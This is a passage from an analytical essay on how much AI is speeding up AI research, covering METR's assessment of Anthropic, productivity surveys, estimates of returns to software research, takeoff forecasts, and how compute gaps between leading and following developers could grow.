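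Still, the outside access clarified how close Anthropic's estimated speedup was to a doubling, which its public statements had left vague. In August 2026, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa compares this with the private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

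The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

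She may be right, but METR's twofold figure does not settle the matter, because the threshold refers to the fastest earlier rate. METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and it lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

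### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had published much larger numbers in June. *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

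In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Anthropic tests every model it releases on how much it can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The faster code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

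The last result shows how well Claude can optimise towards a fixed goal, but it is not a 52-fold gain in software efficiency. The starting code was far from efficient, since a person can make it four times as fast in a working day. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, and the test does not show how much further that code can be improved. Some of it, like the chip code that Cunningham and colleagues mention, has at most a twofold gain left.

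### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa suggests some reasons. AI may use more than twice as many lines of code as a person would for the same function. It also lets people write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered with before, and Kwa considers a case where such code is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may also write code with AI because it is fun.

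Another common complaint is that AI code can pass tests without being good enough to merge. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests on a well-known coding benchmark. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's count, which includes only merged code, because its engineers or its automated reviewer had already had the chance to reject bad changes.

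Even if all the extra code were useful, a researcher's output would grow less than the amount of code, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes half of the working day and becomes eight times as fast, while thinking, meetings and reading results take as long as before. The researcher then gets 1.8 times as much done, and would get only twice as much done if coding took no time at all. This example understates the gain in one way, because researchers can shift towards work that faster coding makes easier. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times the code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher achieves.

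When researchers become more productive, overall progress speeds up by less, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research. By that rule, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would have made overall progress slightly more than twice as fast. But Anthropic's system card for Mythos, which describes the model's tests, put the overall gain "well short of" twofold. Either Kwa's rule is off or the staff overestimated how much AI helped them. The second seems more likely, given what Anthropic itself expected.

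Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, without getting tired. The speedup would apply to everything they do, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

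### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

A 2025 METR trial gives good reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and its main result is out of date. METR (2026) said in its progress report for February 2026 that newer models probably do speed developers up. By then the trial had become hard to repeat. METR (2026) explained in an update that month that the developers who expected most from AI were missing from the study, and 30–50% of those who took part were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The new estimate therefore left out many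 of the cases where AI helped most, and METR called it a likely lower bound on the true effect.

The warning about self-reports has held up better than the 19% figure. Developers in the trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. METR (2026) cited this kind of problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey. METR also criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. The March poll of 130 people was large enough to avoid some of these problems, but its respondents could still share the same bias.

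Surveys can also mix up speed and value. Someone who finishes tasks twice as fast may spend the spare time on tasks that were not worth doing before, and will then produce less than twice the value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in its spring 2026 survey of technical workers. It regards surveys as a useful addition to other evidence, but a flawed one, mainly because people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

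METR's assessment of Anthropic avoids much of this difficulty because the 1.9 comes from the models' scores rather than employees' impressions. However, METR still relies on opinions when it attributes the acceleration to AI.

### Strong at execution, weaker at judgement

Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements of what public models can do. They extend METR's work on "time horizons", which measures the longest tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long people need for them. In Anthropic's account of the earlier results, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks two years later. The horizon had lately been doubling about every four months, and Mythos Preview's horizon of at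 least 16 hours was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

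The difference may arise because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so works best where a computer can check success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. Whether a new research direction was a good choice may become clear only months later, if at all.

Anthropic's evidence on judgement is a little more encouraging. The company picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work so far and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, a few months later, 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the scores are useful for comparing models but do not show that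 Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. One would expect AI to do best on research tasks like this one, which have a clear score.

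Anthropic argues that AI's weak judgement would not stop the acceleration, because most progress in AI is incremental and people who only set directions can steer far more work. Machines would need good judgement to design better machines, as I. J. Good imagined, but a smaller speed-up would not require it. Suppose that choosing what to work on takes a tenth of researchers' time. If AI did everything else instantly, researchers would get ten times as much done. That would be the limit until AI also learned to choose, but it is far above the twofold acceleration that METR estimates.

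Much less is public about other developers. Mowshowitz finds METR's result consistent with what OpenAI has been saying, but a company's statements about itself are weaker evidence than an outside assessment. At Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve produced a measured 1% cut in training time, but that figure covers one set of improvements from 2025 and doesn't show how much AI is speeding up the company's research overall.

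### From twofold to 1.7-fold

METR's twofold figure covers everything that made Anthropic faster, so finding the research speed-up requires separating AI's contribution from the rest. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI has increased the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate.

The number is easy to reproduce. METR's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, which makes the pace due to AI about 1.7. Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives almost the same answer from METR's rounder figure, because 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. (Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 for the index was a different quantity, since it included all causes.)

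The simple calculation also shows how much the result depends on what goes in:

| Total acceleration | AI caused half of it | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

METR either obtained each of these totals or would not find it surprising. An AI contribution of 1.2 would be modest, and one of 2.6 would be enormous. The best guess is the 1.7 in the middle of the table, but the speedup could plausibly be anywhere from slight to more than twofold.

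If the estimate of 1.7 is right, AI is doing much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive, as Lifland and colleagues stress. By Kwa's rule, researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7.

The growth equation requires an even larger gain in productivity. With half the weight on labour (α = 0.5) and λ = 0.5, labour would have to become more than eight times as productive to make research 1.7 times as fast. That is twice what Anthropic's staff reported in March, and hard to believe. Either METR's benchmark trend overstates the acceleration or these example values are too low for this purpose. In particular, λ may be too low because it accounts for duplicated effort when more people work side by side, and the same people working faster probably duplicate less.

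Software efficiency may also be improving more than 1.7 times as fast as before, because total progress includes the contribution of growing training compute, which did not accelerate. If software and compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast as before to make total progress 1.7 times as fast. This software figure would be the relevant one for the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up software improvements.

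The size of the speed-up surprised forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies the question, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A surprising result from one noisy measurement is usually partly noise, so the true value is probably a little lower. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had also put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. In response to METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast of AI that can replace all human AI researchers into 2027.

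### The missing follower

All these figures compare a leading developer with its own past. Whether the lead grows depends on how much AI speeds up the leader compared with the follower, and METR's assessment does not measure a follower.

The effect on the leader's advantage depends on how much AI also speeds up the follower. Suppose a leader and a follower are both improving their software 4-fold a year, and AI then makes the leader's research 1.7 times as fast, which raises its improvement to about 10.6-fold a year. If AI helps the follower equally, the gap stays the same. If the follower's research becomes only 1.2 times as fast, its software improves about 5.3-fold a year and the gap doubles every year. METR would have found the same acceleration at the leader in both cases.

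AI that speeds up both sides equally can still widen the gap if the leader was already pulling away. In the earlier example based on Parrack's estimate, the gap in software grew by a factor of about 1.9 in a year. If AI made both sides 1.7 times as fast, the gap would grow by a factor of about 2.9 in a year. The extra compute would cause the gap, and AI would make it grow faster.

Anthropic made the redactions because it thinks details of its methods could speed up other developers. This is a small piece of evidence that Anthropic knows things its rivals do not, and that a leak would help them. Chinese developers also use AI in their research, but nobody has measured their speed-up the way METR measured Anthropic's.

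## Do the gains compound or fade?

AI that makes research 1.7 times as fast this year could make it three times as fast next year, or the effect could fade as the easy improvements run out. In the growth equation, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research, and α, the weight of AI labour. If α times r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. Several groups have estimated r from the history of software, and most of their central estimates are so close to 1 that small changes in method can reverse the answer.

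### How to estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, because people also run out of easy ideas. Suppose that research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates. The growth equation then implies that the extra effort has exactly offset the rising difficulty, so

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort,

with both rates in doublings per year. For example, image recognition software became twice as efficient about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort had doubled every 12 to 13 months, r would be about 1.4.

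The best data come from chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI converted the gains in strength into equivalent gains in computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests. The estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value is probably below 1.

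In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collected Epoch AI's median estimates for four other fields: 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They added a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, which typically improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers grew by about 7%. Their best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4, partly because most of these figures leave out fine-tuning and new capabilities. Even the chess figure is far above Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.25 for the whole American economy.

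In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) first estimated r for language models using the number of published papers to measure research effort. They got 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. They also estimated it from figures for OpenAI, where staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew about 3-fold. If compute has two thirds of the weight in research, as they assume, r is about 0.96.

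The newest estimate, from Tadepalli in October 2026, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He divided efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold.

### Why the estimates are fragile

Counting papers gives an r for language models about twice as high as counting OpenAI's staff and compute does. Both counts leave out relevant research. Counting language papers misses work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that largely produced the residual connections language models use. Counting OpenAI's staff misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic effort has grown more slowly than effort at companies. If so, including it would raise r.

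Outside chess, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for efficiency in each field, so it could not check whether the equation fitted the data. Many of the figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. A developer can run more AI researchers when models need less compute to run, but the image recognition estimate, for example, measures the drop in compute needed to train them. Tadepalli mainly used the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. This is closer to what the loop requires, but the data cover less than two years and only models with public weights.

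Tadepalli also drew his inputs at random 200,000 times from their plausible ranges, and the loop sustained itself in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges are rough. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all his other inputs together. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth.

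Even a perfect measurement of the past might mislead, because economists developed the equation for economies where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automated research could multiply the workforce by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation implies a company with infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though those researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

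The models also represent smarter AI as a larger number of AIs, if they include gains in intelligence at all. Ord calls the usual result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, and suggests that it may be a lower bound, because developers could also use the AI to make smarter models. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower the result, because intelligence may matter more to research than the number of AIs but has probably grown more slowly than effective compute.

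### Better data and a few big ideas

All these estimates attribute software progress to research effort. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* questions this. Its best guess is that software efficiency has recently grown about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would compound to about a million-fold gain. The essay argues that new algorithms are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the two models have fairly similar designs.

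Much of the gain probably came from better data. Developers used to train on raw web text, and now they filter it heavily and add text that other models have written. Learning from a stronger model can take especially little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed only 3% of the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data.

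This spending complicates estimates of r. If outside experts wrote the data that improved the models, an estimate based on a developer's own staff gives those staff too much credit and overestimates r. But AI might learn to make such data too. Epoch AI thinks an intelligence explosion might even be possible through better training tasks alone, without new algorithms.

A few large innovations may account for most of the rest. In one study the essay discusses, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data explain most of an estimated 20,000-fold gain. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so developers could record rapid software progress by training bigger models, without any new ideas.

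These findings affect r in opposite directions. Earlier estimates for language models assumed that efficiency grew 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, those estimates would roughly double, because the formula is based on doublings and 10-fold growth is about twice as many doublings as 3-fold growth. That is less than the several-fold rise Epoch AI expects. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs would rise from 0.96 to about 2.0, but it would fall back to about 1 if half of the measured progress came from larger training runs rather than research. Weighing both effects, Epoch AI considers a software-driven explosion less likely than before, but still possible.

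### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company. Each human gives way to 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and compute stays constant from then on. The results depend mainly on three numbers:

- The initial speed-up: software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
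- The returns to research after that: progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating further, at least at first.
- The distance to the limits of software: efficiency can still improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that three or more years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten or more. Since it attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

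The 60% figure is only weak evidence that gains compound. At the median, software progress starts at eight times its old speed. If it stayed at that speed, the company would make eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of total progress, and so pass the three-year mark without further acceleration. Ten years of total progress in one year is a better test, because software progress would have to average 20 times its old speed, and few of the simulations start that fast.

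The estimate of returns involves more guesswork than it appears to. It corresponds to α times r in the growth equation and has a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought started with the 1.4 from image recognition and doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces smarter models. It then raised the figure to 4 to account for improvements made after the main stage of training. It lowered the figure to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods suited to ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software improves. Each of these adjustments changed the figure by more than the 0.2 that separates the median from the threshold of 1.

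If the returns stay high, AI progress could accelerate quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, assuming r between 1.2 and 1.9, full automation and no other bottlenecks.

Progress that fades can be fast at first. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. AI makes about five years' worth of progress in the first year, one and a half in the second and one in the third. For the follower, a short burst like this could be almost as bad as an explosion. Forethought puts recent growth in effective compute at about 10-fold a year. A leader that made three years' worth of progress in one year would multiply its effective compute by 1,000. If the follower's still grew 10-fold, the ratio between the two would grow 100-fold in that year.

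### How far can software go?

Forethought's range for the limits of software has two parts, the first of which is the gap in efficiency between AI training and human learning. Forethought estimates that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ operations in the brain, while training the first AI that can replace researchers might take 10²⁸. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, or between 100-fold and a million-fold given the uncertainty. The brain is a working example of this efficiency, although comparing its operations with a computer's is speculative.

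The second part is how far software could go beyond the brain. Forethought lists reasons to think human learning is inefficient. People take in little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work, and seldom learn from ideal teaching material. Forethought added up such factors and got between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but lowered the top to 10 because 14 looked extremely high and some factors might overlap.

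Past gains are much smaller than this. According to Forethought, Epoch AI estimates that training a model as good as GPT-2 became about 100 times as efficient in three years, and has no examples of much larger gains. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. The later study's 20,000-fold gain is larger, but it is extrapolated to training runs 100,000 times as large as any in the study's experiments.

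The limits would affect progress long before software reached them. In Forethought's simulation, returns start at 1.2 and fall steadily as software approaches its limits, dropping below 1 a sixth of the way there. If the limits are 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of Forethought's range, progress stops accelerating once software has improved about 70-fold. So in the median case, the gains compound for a while and then fade, with most of the possible improvement still to come.

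### Forecasts from late 2026

Several forecasters have extrapolated from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must be getting about ten times as much done. She starts from a four- to nine-fold gain in labour and raises it because ideas have since become harder to find. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

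That condition matters a great deal because, by her own reasoning, faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old speed. If its contribution stopped growing at tenfold, progress would slow again.

The AI Futures Project made several extrapolations of when AI could do AI research so well that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Lifland and colleagues report these results:

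| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in research judgement | The recent pace continues without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in automation at Anthropic | AI's share of research tasks keeps rising as it has recently | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own estimates | The reports are accurate and the gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software progress feeds itself | 2027 |
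| Their full model | AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, because the speed-up would then have grown more slowly. The forecasters have moved this milestone to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

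Most of these methods do not require gains to compound. The first one extrapolates the current pace in a straight line and still gives a date of 2027. If the forecasts come true, we will know that AI can take over research, but not whether α times r is above 1 once it has.

The forecasts also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several rely on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the redacted assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. That does not make the result wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the five extrapolations as independent confirmations.

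### Why the gains might fade

In September 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI could do almost all research tasks without causing an intelligence explosion. He compares research with software engineering. AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers. These companies release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

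Narayanan also warns that more output may not mean more progress. In science, individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because people who use the same models may end up with similar ideas. Any developer that runs thousands of copies of one model as its research staff would also have this problem. The copies would duplicate more of each other's work, which would lower λ in the growth equation.

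METR's later finding is some evidence against Narayanan's view, because Anthropic's benchmark scores rose faster, as did its volume of code. But those benchmarks leave out much of the work he has in mind. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, and people to do the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. People would then remain the bottleneck, which Narayanan welcomes because it keeps them in control.

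Researchers can partly measure how quickly that remaining work shrinks. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to estimate how fast human-only work disappears. In his model, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that AI could not yet do. He concludes that this is probably fast enough to sustain the loop, and that slow efficiency gains are a more likely obstacle than tasks that need humans.

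Tadepalli's calculation assumes that task length is a good measure of difficulty. That may hold for coding tasks with a clear goal, but deciding which result to trust can take a researcher five minutes and still be beyond an AI that completes 16-hour coding tasks. If this kind of judgement improves more slowly than execution, as METR's tests suggest, his model overstates how quickly the human bottleneck disappears. It would also overstate this if people had to check the AI's results before anyone could build on them.

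AI could help research a lot even if the gains fade. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants made it easier to train larger models, but argued that self-improvement would not lead to a fast take-off.

### Where the estimates fall

Which of the three regimes these estimates fall in also depends on α, and the sources disagree about its value. Forethought lowered its estimate by only a quarter to allow for fixed experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two thirds of the weight in research, which leaves one third for AI labour. They therefore divided their estimates by three, which put all of them below 1.

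The table below gives the limits on the gap in effective compute when the leading company has 3.5 times the follower's compute. It uses the formula for two developers that learn nothing from each other, and treats all the estimates as measures of the same r.

| Basis of the estimate | r | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | about 1,600 | 21 | 15 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | trillions | 35 | 21 |
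| Tadepalli | 1.07 | no limit | 63 | 28 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | no limit | about 1,200 | 94 |
| Language model papers | 1.89 | no limit | over 10¹⁹ | about 2,100 |

If AI labour has its full weight, the gap grows faster and faster under three of the five estimates. The estimates of 0.96 and 1.07 are too uncertain to distinguish from 1, where the gap grows exponentially. With a weight of one third, the gap levels off under every central estimate, though in the last row it first grows 600-fold. Forethought's 1.2 already includes α, so it implies that the gap has no limit as long as returns don't fall below 1.

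People who disagree about whether the gap would settle may therefore disagree more about how much AI researchers can achieve without more experiments than about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

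## How much faster does extra compute make research?

A developer with extra chips can run more AI researchers, more experiments, or both. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and might do research about 1.9 times as fast. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, this estimate matches the growth equation if λ, the exponent on research effort, is about 0.5.

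### Countries and companies

With the same exponent, the national compute ratio of 9 would make American research three times as fast, but only if each country used all its chips for one project. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

The compute ratio between companies depends on which ones you compare. The AI Futures Project estimated that America had only five times China's compute. In the same estimate, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. On those figures, OpenAI had five to ten times DeepSeek's compute, enough to do research 2.2 to 3.2 times as fast.

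The project points out that China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than America does. It put China's share of the world's compute at 15%. If half of that went to a single effort, that effort would have about as much compute as OpenAI, and OpenAI would lose its speed advantage even though the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same.

The exponent matters as much as the ratio. In the table below, the follower doubles its software efficiency in a year and learns nothing from the leader.

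| Exponent (λ) | Leader's research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Gap in effective compute after a year, starting from 3.5 | Leader's research speed with 9 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | about 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | about 6.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | about 10 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | about 20 | 9 |

Nobody has a good measurement of the exponent λ. Tadepalli notes that data on past progress identify λ only jointly with the other exponents. The data therefore provide some evidence about r but don't determine λ. Gan only assumed the value of 0.5, so it does not support Parrack's figure.

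The exponent on compute should also rise as AI takes over research. Suppose the two companies have equally good human staffs, and AI does none of the work. Extra chips then only let the leader run more experiments. If experiments have half the weight in research and λ is 0.5, having 3.5 times the chips makes the leader about 1.4 times as fast. Once AI does all the work that people did, the same chips also give the leader 3.5 times the labour, and it becomes 1.9 times as fast. Parrack also expects a compute advantage to turn increasingly into a speed advantage as AI improves.

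### How much compute goes to experiments?

Developers spend most of their research compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

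The OpenAI figure is for 2024, when the company owned hardly any chips, so Epoch AI could treat its cloud bills as its whole compute budget. The Chinese figures come from stock market filings that cover parts of 2024 and 2025. All three are shares of spending, and the experiments' share of actual computation is probably lower because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a big training run.

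OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final training runs, 24 times as much as Z.ai (roughly $190 million) and 41 times as much as MiniMax (roughly $110 million). If a dollar bought the same amount of computing everywhere, an exponent of 0.5 would make OpenAI's research five to six times as fast as theirs. But Z.ai and MiniMax are two of the smaller Chinese developers, and Parrack's figure of 3.5 is a better guide to the strongest ones.

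There are no public figures for how developers divide research compute between running experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues list this split among the data governments should consider requiring. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish an audited breakdown. Their sample disclosure gives 64% to research that improves capabilities, but they made up that number to show the format.

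### The bottleneck objection

The usual objection to a self-sustaining software loop is that AI research requires running experiments to find out what works. A large AI workforce could design better experiments and waste less compute, but eventually there would be little left to optimise, and ideas would keep getting harder to find. Tom Davidson set out this objection and argued against it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

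Economists would state the objection with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

L is AI labour and E is experiment compute, both measured as multiples of their starting levels. The weight a measures how much labour matters at the start, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more labour can make up for scarce experiments. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the simpler one used so far, in which labour has a fixed weight.

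If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Adding AI researchers then brings research effort closer to a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × E. The next table shows the effect of adding labour when experiment compute stays fixed and a is 0.5.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
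| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

A thousandfold increase in labour is realistic. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas frontier companies employ thousands.

The first column of results shows why the question is hard to settle with current data. Ten times the labour raises research effort to between 1.8 and 3.2 times its old level for every elasticity in the table. An acceleration like METR's twofold figure for Anthropic could therefore happen with a severe bottleneck or with none.

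For the race, a bottleneck removes the feedback. Once labour is abundant, research effort depends only on E, so the weight of AI labour falls to zero (α = 0). The limit on the gap is then the one without feedback:

gap → k^(1 + r).

If one company has 3.5 times the compute of another, this limit is about 10 when r is 0.83, the estimate from chess, and about 37 when r is 1.89, the estimate from papers on language models. With full feedback, the limit would be about 1,600 using the chess estimate, and there would be no limit using the language model estimate.

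If σ is above 1, labour instead comes to dominate as it grows, its starting weight stops mattering, and the loop sustains itself whenever r is above 1. Whitfill and Wu derive both results. They also note that progress could explode despite a bottleneck if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But in that case a fixed group of human researchers with fixed compute could have caused the explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

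### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how far companies shifted toward compute when it became cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should shift a lot.

The first version counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this estimate, AI labour can replace experiment compute rather well, and compute is not a hard bottleneck.

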